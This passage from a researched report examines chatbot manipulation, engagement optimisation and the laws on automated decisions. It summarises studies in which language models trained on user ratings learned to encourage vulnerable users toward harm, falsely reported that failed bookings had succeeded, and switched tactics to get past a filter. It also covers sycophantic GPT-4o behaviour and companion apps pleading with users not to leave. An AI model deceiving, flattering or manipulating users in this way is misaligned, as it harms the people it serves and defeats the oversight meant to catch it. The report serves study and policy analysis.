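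The system can identify susceptible users quite poorly and still send them the plea, because the plea works better than the suggestion for anyone with more than a 10% chance of being susceptible. In the last row, 80% of susceptible users write after midnight, but so do 10% of the others, so only 14% of the people who write after midnight are susceptible. That is still above 10%, so the system sends the plea to all of them, including 9,800 people on whom it has no effect. Nobody at the company needs to have thought about loneliness, because the software used only the time of day.

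Accurate targeting also makes the tactic hard to find. If only 2% of users get the plea, an auditor who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of never seeing it.

Whether a company keeps the plea depends on what it measures. If the plea drove people away within a year, a company that optimised for yearly retention might drop it, while one that counted only today's minutes of use would keep it.

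### A system that picks the most persuasive reply

Researchers have built a chatbot that works much like the formula. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to language models about political issues. The researchers used 56,283 of the conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

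With freely downloadable models, this selection increased the average change of opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. It favoured replies with many claims, and the share of claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had asked for false ones. False claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

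The experiments give less support to the fear that chatbots will find each person's weak point. Giving the models information about the participant, such as age, party and existing opinion, added only 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. But studying opinions about public policy may be a poor way to find a susceptible minority. Knowing that someone is currently lonely might also be more useful to a chatbot than knowing how they vote.

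### Training on approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) created a susceptible minority among their simulated users, who were played by language models. They took a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely and trained it further on these users' ratings. Each round of training moved the model towards replies with very good ratings and away from those with very bad ones.

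In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Some gave good ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held in a version where the model wasn't told they were gullible.

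In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user being able to see it, and the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the first model began talking users out of booking instead. Standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) often found no change in the harmful models.

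The users were simulated, and the researchers wrote some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do so. It does make the worked example more plausible, because the model found and exploited a 2% minority without being instructed to look for one.

People reward some bad advice, according to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). After discussing a conflict with a sycophantic model, participants rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would return than people who used a less flattering one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, perhaps partly because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Participants only reported what they intended to do, and might have acted differently afterwards. But a company that trains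 on ratings would reinforce the flattery. OpenAI faced this problem in 2025, when it withdrew an update to ChatGPT.

### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. Many users say goodbye before they close the app, and the chatbot's reply can keep them there longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps 200 times each. In each test, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers then classified the replies by hand.

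| App | Replies they classed as emotionally manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, while others pleaded, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The audit could not establish what caused the replies. A company may have asked for them or trained its model on what kept people talking, but a model could also have learned them from romantic fiction. The result for Flourish suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

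To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. Those who got a polite farewell stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. Those who were told that the chatbot existed only for them and needed them stayed 42 seconds. The most effective reply hinted that the chatbot had "one more thing" to say, and people who received it stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages.

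Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after each of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. Of 250 people who kept writing, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many apologised to the chatbot or reassured it. This is better evidence of manipulation than the extra minutes alone, since people were continuing a conversation they were trying to end. Still, the participants were paid to talk to a stranger's chatbot, and they lost only a minute and a half.

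A company that also watched for annoyed customers might not remove the most effective tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The average was 74 for the chatbot that grabbed the user's arm, 46 for a neutral farewell and 43 for the hint. People recognised the hint as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but it did not make them more likely to say they would leave.

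Longer relationships with chatbots are harder to study. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined records of people who had exchanged up to tens of thousands of messages with chatbots over a few months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. People enjoying a long conversation may be more likely to become romantic, so the romance may not have prolonged it. But if romantic replies do prolong conversations, software optimised for conversation length would favour them, whatever their effect on the user.

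### Feeds and hidden persuasion

An early experiment tested whether the selection of posts in a feed can affect emotions. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of friends' emotional posts from some users' feeds. The study covered 689,003 people, and Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published it in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own posts, by about 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. Facebook had not told the users about the experiment, which caused an outcry. The effect was tiny, and the words in a post are only a rough guide to how someone feels. The researchers also chose which kinds of posts to hide, so the study is evidence that a feed can influence emotions, but not that optimisation will lead it to do so.

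*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that tested for manipulation nobody requested. The 10,101 participants, in the UK, the US and India, considered a policy, an investment or a food supplement. A third of them read cards arguing for one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

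Another model then checked the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they had not. Giving the model a goal was therefore enough to produce some manipulative tactics, even when its instructions told it to be honest.

Using more tactics did not reliably make the chatbot more influential. In the policy conversations, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Conversations with appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to end with the person agreeing, perhaps because such appeals put people off or because the model used them on people who were already resisting. An optimising system would probably drop tactics that don't work, but the ones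 it kept could be harder to recognise.

Much of chatbots' influence seems to come from the amount of information they supply. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with champion debaters who had prepared for about eight hours. The chatbots moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the chatbots to the speed and length of human messages, the chatbots were only as persuasive as debaters who had received further coaching. Overall, this looks more like argument than manipulation, provided the claims are true.

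Five to ten months later, the chatbots' average effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of one chatbot's effect remained after a month.

These participants had agreed to discuss politics, which people may rarely do with a chatbot at home. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a general-purpose assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers instructed it to argue secretly against some users' opinions of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally.

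Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument with a chatbot moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. The main obstacle was a lack of opportunities to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret persuasion group had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group never had such a conversation. If the persuasion had no effect on those people, it moved the rest by about 0.057, which is still very little.

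This is reassuring about a company that wants to secretly change its users' politics, but less so about software that maximises time spent, because such software doesn't need a particular topic to come up. A companion app can try to keep users each time they say goodbye, and a feed can do so each time a video ends.

### Whether people were still deliberating

A change of opinion alone does not show whether someone was persuaded or manipulated. Asking people does not settle this, because those who were successfully deceived will not report it. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Even this does not prove that anything bypassed people's deliberation, because they may have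 weighed the arguments carefully but been unable to check them.

Telling people when a tactic is being used tests the hidden-influence account more directly. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to move people towards a negative belief, and some participants saw a notice whenever it used a manipulative tactic. Their beliefs moved by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 for people who saw no notices. Much of the influence seems to have depended on people not recognising the tactics. But repeated warnings might also make people distrust a good argument, so a fair test would need to put the same notices on honest replies.

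Experiments can also miss small groups of susceptible people. The companion experiment had roughly 200 people for each kind of farewell, so a 2% minority would have been about four of them. In the basic income experiment, the average would be the same whether everybody had moved by 0.034 standard deviations or 2% had moved by 1.7 and the rest not at all. A company with millions of users could look for such a group in its own records. It could also switch a tactic off for a random half of its users and compare the two halves months later. It would have to measure something other than time spent, such as whether people had meant to stay.

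## Ways to intervene against manipulation

A company that finds a susceptible group in its records needs someone with the power to act on the finding, but that person cannot review decisions one by one as a benefits officer does. A feed that shows 200 items a day to each of 100 million people involves 20 billion choices a day. Checking each one for ten seconds would take almost seven million reviewers working eight-hour days.

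Appeals are not suited to manipulation either, because there is no single decision to contest and the user may not notice that anything happened. People therefore have to intervene in whatever produces the choices, or give users a way to stop it themselves.

### Choosing what the software maximises

Managers decide whether software should maximise minutes, ratings or something else. They could also subtract something for unwanted use:

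a*(u) = arg max over a of E[r − λh | a, u]

As before, a is a possible message, u is what the system knows about the user, and r is 1 if the user stays. The new variable h is 1 if the user stays against her wishes. The company could estimate h by asking a sample of users afterwards. λ is the weight the company gives to h.

In the earlier example, a lonely chatbot's plea always worked on a susceptible 2% of users, while a friendly suggestion kept 10% of any group talking. If everyone who stays because of the plea regrets it and nobody regrets the suggestion, then for a user known to be susceptible, the plea is worth 1 − λ and the suggestion 0.1. The software therefore drops the plea for that user only when the penalty λ is above 0.9. With λ at 0.5, it would stop sending the plea to after-midnight users as a group, because only 14% of them are susceptible and the plea would be worth just 0.07.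 But it would still send the plea to anyone it could identify as susceptible, so a weak penalty stops only the poorly targeted uses of a tactic.

A strong penalty costs money, because without the plea the app would lose 1,800 of the 11,800 conversations that precise targeting kept going. The term h is also only a proxy, because it relies on what users report.

### Testing before release: the GPT-4o update

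Companies often test a change on a small share of users (an A/B test) before releasing it to everyone, so that someone can read the results and stop the release. OpenAI had this check and several others in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, but it still had to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI's updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

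OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers on several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the model's memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Williams and colleagues had produced a similar effect the year before by training a small model on simulated users' ratings.

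OpenAI's standard tests before release looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not name flattery as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The expert testers had noticed a real problem, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive signals from users and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was badly suited to finding sycophancy, since a model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on a test that measures whether they are pleased.

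| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release and began monitoring early use |
| Sunday 27 April | Recognised the problem and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Finished the restoration for free users, with paying users to follow that day |

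The last entry is The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). It took about three days to notice the problem and about one to restore the old model, much faster than with Robodebt, which ran for years. OpenAI still had the previous version and could replace the model for everybody at once. The fault was also easy to see. A plea that reached only 2% of users, all of them lonely, would probably not have caused such an outcry, and a company earning money from it would have had less reason to act.

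OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and announce even subtle updates. It had not announced the April update because it expected little change. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback. If OpenAI keeps the promise about blocking releases, its testers will have much more power than they had in April. But the company made these commitments to itself and would also judge whether it had kept them.

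### Passing a user in crisis to human help

Some individual conversations do call for intervention. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana, a girl from Colorado who began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. This does not establish that a chatbot caused her death, but a person who learned that she was in danger could have tried to help.

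The usual method is software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking and responds with the details of a crisis service. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an app has a million users a day, 1,500 of them in crisis, and that its software recognises 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Each day it will flag 1,350 people in crisis, miss 150, and flag almost 10,000 who are not in crisis. Showing a helpline number to everyone it flags costs very little, but giving each of them 20 minutes with a trained listener would take about 470 people working eight-hour shifts.

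Showing a helpline number is a weak form of escalation because nobody receives the case unless the user makes contact. A stronger version would offer to connect the user immediately and keep the chatbot from resuming a romantic or dependent role in the meantime. The company should also count how many people reached help, which is hard to infer from how often the chatbot displayed the number.

### The law in the European Union

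Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

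The ban applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or its effect. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, it can cover a system that learned manipulation from its training data or from human feedback, even though the word "purposefully" might seem to exclude tactics that software found by trial and error. The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, but they do not bind the courts.

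The harm threshold is harder to meet. A chatbot that delays someone's goodbye by a minute and a half has not done significant harm. Under the Act, harm may build up over time, so years of such delays could count. But a regulator would have to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else in the user's life.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise distort their ability to choose freely. The ban applies whether or not the interface causes harm. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer a version of each recommendation system without profiling. Users of these larger platforms can therefore turn off a personalised feed without proving that it harmed them.

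But Article 25 does not apply to practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, and many companion apps probably do not count as online platforms under the Act. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) argue that the Act's scope and enforcement are not enough to prevent harmful design.

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act to fill some of these gaps. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that the proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every trader with an online interface, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

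The proposal also blacklists ten designs, such as false low-stock claims, pre-ticked boxes and nagging pop-ups, according to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026). Regulators would not have to prove that a blacklisted design is unfair in each case. This matters because existing law often prohibits such designs already, yet they have continued to spread while regulators worked through complex legal assessments, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) cites the existing coverage as a reason not to pass a new law. It adds that EU law already guarantees human oversight where automation is involved. That guarantee is weak for feeds, because the right to human intervention applies only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and the choice of the next video will hardly ever qualify.

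For features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and rewards for daily use, the proposed Digital Fairness Act mainly requires an off switch. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that it and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Digital Fairness Act would also treat continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, so consumer law could protect people who never buy anything.

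### The law in California and Colorado

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. The laws in California, New York and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

California's companion chatbot law has applied since January 2026. Operators must tell users that a companion chatbot is AI if users could reasonably mistake it for a human. They must also publish a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm that refers users to a crisis service. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado* reports that California has since added further duties for chatbots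 available to children, including documented risk assessments and default settings that only a parent can change.

Colorado's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals more directly with the tactics. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), operators must estimate users' ages. For users they know to be minors, they may not offer points or rewards for engagement, and they must take "technically feasible measures" to prevent sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. They must also give minors and their parents tools to manage privacy and account settings. For all users, operators need a protocol for messages about suicide or self-harm, and must report on it each year to the state's attorney general.

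The ban on simulated dependence would probably cover a chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it needs her. It might not cover a chatbot that hints it has one more thing to say, because the hint appeals to curiosity instead. A chatbot could legally send either message to an adult.

*Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents consider the law weak because phrases such as "reasonable measures" give companies too much discretion. Healthier Colorado (2026), which supported the bill, calls it one of the strongest in the country and points to the penalty of $1,000 per violation with no overall cap. But a large penalty does not make vague wording clearer. It may lead cautious companies to do more than the law requires, while bolder ones argue that their measures were reasonable.

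Detailed rules could clarify the duties. Colorado's Department of Law published a draft on 6 October 2026 that also covers the state's law on automated decisions, and held a hearing on 26 October. The department kept the January start date but said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a statement does not bind the attorney general, and asks for at least 12 months after the final rules. The privacy group EPIC and two other advocacy groups want stronger rules. An enforcement policy limited to intentional violations would miss manipulation that software learned without anyone intending it.

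### Bans, duties and switches

Bans make most sense for tactics that people wouldn't choose for themselves. Few people want fake notifications, and banning them doesn't stop a company from informing its customers. Bans work less well for features that some people enjoy, such as autoplay, which helps a parent whose hands are full but harms a teenager who meant to go to sleep.

The think tank ITIF (2026) objects to the whole category of addictive design. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it, and that "excessive" use could just as easily describe books or television. ITIF is right that heavy use does not prove addiction, but an off switch can be justified without a diagnosis, because a person may reasonably want to turn off a feature that wastes her evening. The objection is stronger against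 a compulsory ban and against fines that depend on what an official considers excessive. Regulators would have a stronger case if they asked whether people had meant to stay on the platform as long as they did.

American lawmakers also have to respect freedom of speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, but the Court left open how to treat feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A law against particular chatbot statements is more open to a free-speech challenge than a duty to disclose that the chatbot is AI or to offer a switch. Colorado's law states that it does not authorise content moderation that conflicts with the US Constitution. This limit may reassure judges, but it does not specify which statements operators can lawfully be required to prevent.

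Switches largely avoid both objections because the user decides, but they help only those who use them. Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told US senators in January 2024 that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's, though linking takes two people and may put teenagers off. In the North American thermostat study, people overrode the power company 12.9% of the time, but they could feel that their homes were hot. Someone whose feed keeps her up has less to prompt her to intervene. Neither figure measures how many people would turn off autoplay, and platforms seldom publish that data.

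The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal of the digital rights group EDRi, it rejected the idea partly because of the disruption to business models and consumers' experience. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who favoured EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. These respondents are not a cross-section of the public, but their answer undermines the assumption that consumers want the features on. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) calls for features that encourage people to spend time or money to be off by default. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies make the choice tiresome and people blame the law.

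*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists, as part of the proposal, a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new duties. The ban should cover a switch that a company hides or keeps turning back on, but it would not help people who never look for the switch.

Operators' duties matter most for people who keep using a platform against their own wishes. The law can require a company to search its records for small groups of such users, and to give a named employee the power to stop the practices that keep them there. A regulator could also test the default setting by having a platform turn autoplay off for a random half of its new users and leave it on for the rest. If most of the first half turn it on, they presumably want it. If hardly anyone in either half changes the setting, the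 company is in effect choosing for nearly all of them, and the off switch has very little effect.

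## What the law requires for decisions about people

Laws on automated decisions mostly don't cover feeds. Colorado's new act, for example, excludes advertising, search, product recommendations and content moderation. It applies to decisions in areas such as housing, credit and public benefits, where a person can identify a refusal and ask a human to review it. Whether the person has a legal right to that review usually depends on how much of the decision was automated, and lawmakers have set quite different thresholds.

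| Law | Decisions it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | In force, with an amendment under negotiation |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (UK) | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | In force since February |
| AI Act (EU) | Listed uses of AI, however much people are involved | Oversight duties start on 2 December 2027 |
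| Senate Bill 26-189 (Colorado) | Important decisions that software "materially influences" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit may delay enforcement |
| Privacy regulations (California) | Important decisions in which software replaces people | Duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 1120 (California) | Health insurers' use of software to judge medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |

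### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may make a solely automated decision with serious effects on a person only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In the third, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to the authorising law. Benefits agencies usually act under a statute, so a refused applicant's right to human intervention may differ between EU countries.

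Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by having an employee routinely apply the software's result. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. This is close to the test that Bygrave proposed for the 1995 Directive.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA would not fully explain the score and argued that the bank had made the decision. A German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's step had counted, the woman could have asked for an explanation only from the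 bank, which did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two organisations. The Court did not specify how closely a decision must follow a score to count as relying "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 99% of people with a poor score clearly meets that test, but one that refuses 60% might not. In February 2025 the Court added that people can demand an intelligible account of the procedure actually applied to their data, in a case about a phone company that had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month.

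In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The new text would list when organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could make the decision. A lender with enough staff to read every application could then automate refusals without asking for consent, although applicants could still obtain human intervention afterwards.

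Member states' governments agreed their position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The main changes White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* concern personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, and White lists none to Article 22. The Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data could still affect automated decisions, because a contractor that scores coded files might then argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Council kept the existing definition. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has its own position, so the present Article 22 continues to apply.

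### The United Kingdom's reform

The UK inherited Article 22 and replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When organisations judge whether involvement is meaningful, they must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can define the phrase further in regulations.

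Organisations no longer need a contract, consent or a specific law before they automate a significant decision, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. They must instead tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The police and intelligence services have separate rules.

The reform is usually described as a loosening, and it does loosen the rules for companies that want to automate. Its safeguards also apply to public bodies, so a British benefits applicant has a clearer right to human intervention than she would if Parliament had kept the EU's text. The value of that right will depend largely on how the courts and any future regulations define "meaningful".

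### The EU AI Act

The AI Act lists uses of AI that it classifies as high-risk, whether or not the decision is solely automated. One part of the list covers essential services. It includes public authorities' use of AI to grant, refuse, reduce or reclaim benefits, as well as credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the triage of emergency patients. A private health insurer's use of AI to reject a claim does not obviously fall under this part, because the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing.

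Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not give an applicant the right to have an overseer review their case, although another article provides a right to an explanation.

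A system on the list is not high-risk if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless it profiles people, as most benefit scores do. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt used simple arithmetic, dividing a yearly income by 26, so the Act's oversight duties would probably not have applied to it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply. Until these duties apply, Article 22 and national law remain the main sources of a right to human intervention in the EU.

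### Colorado's law on automated decisions

In 2024, Colorado passed an AI act that required annual impact assessments and reasonable care against discrimination. After industry objected, the legislature delayed the act and then replaced it in May 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, is narrower, but a decision is not exempt just because a person is involved. The new act applies when software's output is more than a "de minimis", or negligible, factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people.

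Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer must explain the decision and the software's role in it in plain language. The person may then correct wrong facts, though not predictions or scores, and ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the output, and "not default to the system output". These requirements cover several of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out, but the act does not mention how much time the reviewer needs.

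The act's exemptions cover many of the decisions that people most want reviewed. The act treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law against unfair discrimination by algorithms. It exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from most of its duties. HIPAA counts Medicaid as a health plan, so a cut in home care like Tammy Dobbs's would probably be exempt. The act also excludes fraud prevention software, and an agency with a system like MiDAS could try to use that exclusion.

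The act covers public benefits, but a deployer must be "a person doing business in Colorado", and it is unclear whether a state benefits office fits that description. A company that decides applications on the state's behalf fits it better.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so refused applicants cannot sue under it themselves. Before any action, a deployer normally gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. That is unlikely to be enough to investigate many individual refusals.

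Elon Musk's company xAI added to the uncertainty by challenging the 2024 act in federal court on 9 April 2026. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that the case could also delay the replacement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was suspended, while LawFuel refers to an injunction. A pause in enforcing the repealed act, whether agreed or ordered, would not necessarily cover the new one. The attorney general has continued to prepare for 1 January, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date.

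### California's privacy regulations

California's rules start on the same day but have a much higher threshold, applying only when a business uses software's output to make a significant decision without "human involvement". According to Zweifel-Keegan, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

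A business covered by the rules must either let people opt out of the automated decision or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn it. It must also tell people beforehand how the software works and what will happen if they opt out. Exceptions include some software that assesses applicants' ability for hiring or admission decisions, if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate.

The rules cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not public benefits or insurance as such. They are part of a privacy law for businesses, which covers a company only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns over half its revenue from selling or sharing personal data. Colorado has no such size limit and includes non-profits.

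A Californian company can therefore avoid the duties by giving a competent employee real authority over each decision. This incentive is sensible if regulators check what the employee does. Under Colorado's law, involving such an employee does less to reduce a company's duties, but a person who is refused has a chance of review even if the employee was involved.

### Doctors and insurers' software

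Some American states have rules about who may make decisions on medical care. California's SB 1120 applies when health insurers, or firms working for them, use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and they must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances.

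SB 1120 does not let insurers deny treatment using software alone, but they can still use software to approve it. The law covers any algorithm or software tool, so its scope does not depend on what counts as AI.

Its main gap is that federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most American workers with insurance from an employer. Private Medicare plans instead follow federal rules, which since 2024 have required decisions based on the individual patient. A suitable health professional must also review any denial made on medical grounds. The federal agency that runs Medicare has said that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care after a hospital stay. The UnitedHealth lawsuit alleges that the company ended care on this basis.

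In 2025, Texas barred automated systems from making, even in part, a denial on medical grounds. An Arizona law that took effect in mid-2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent judgement. None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review, so to catch doctors who sign denials in seconds, regulators would need records of how long reviews take.

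### A refusal confirmed in ten seconds

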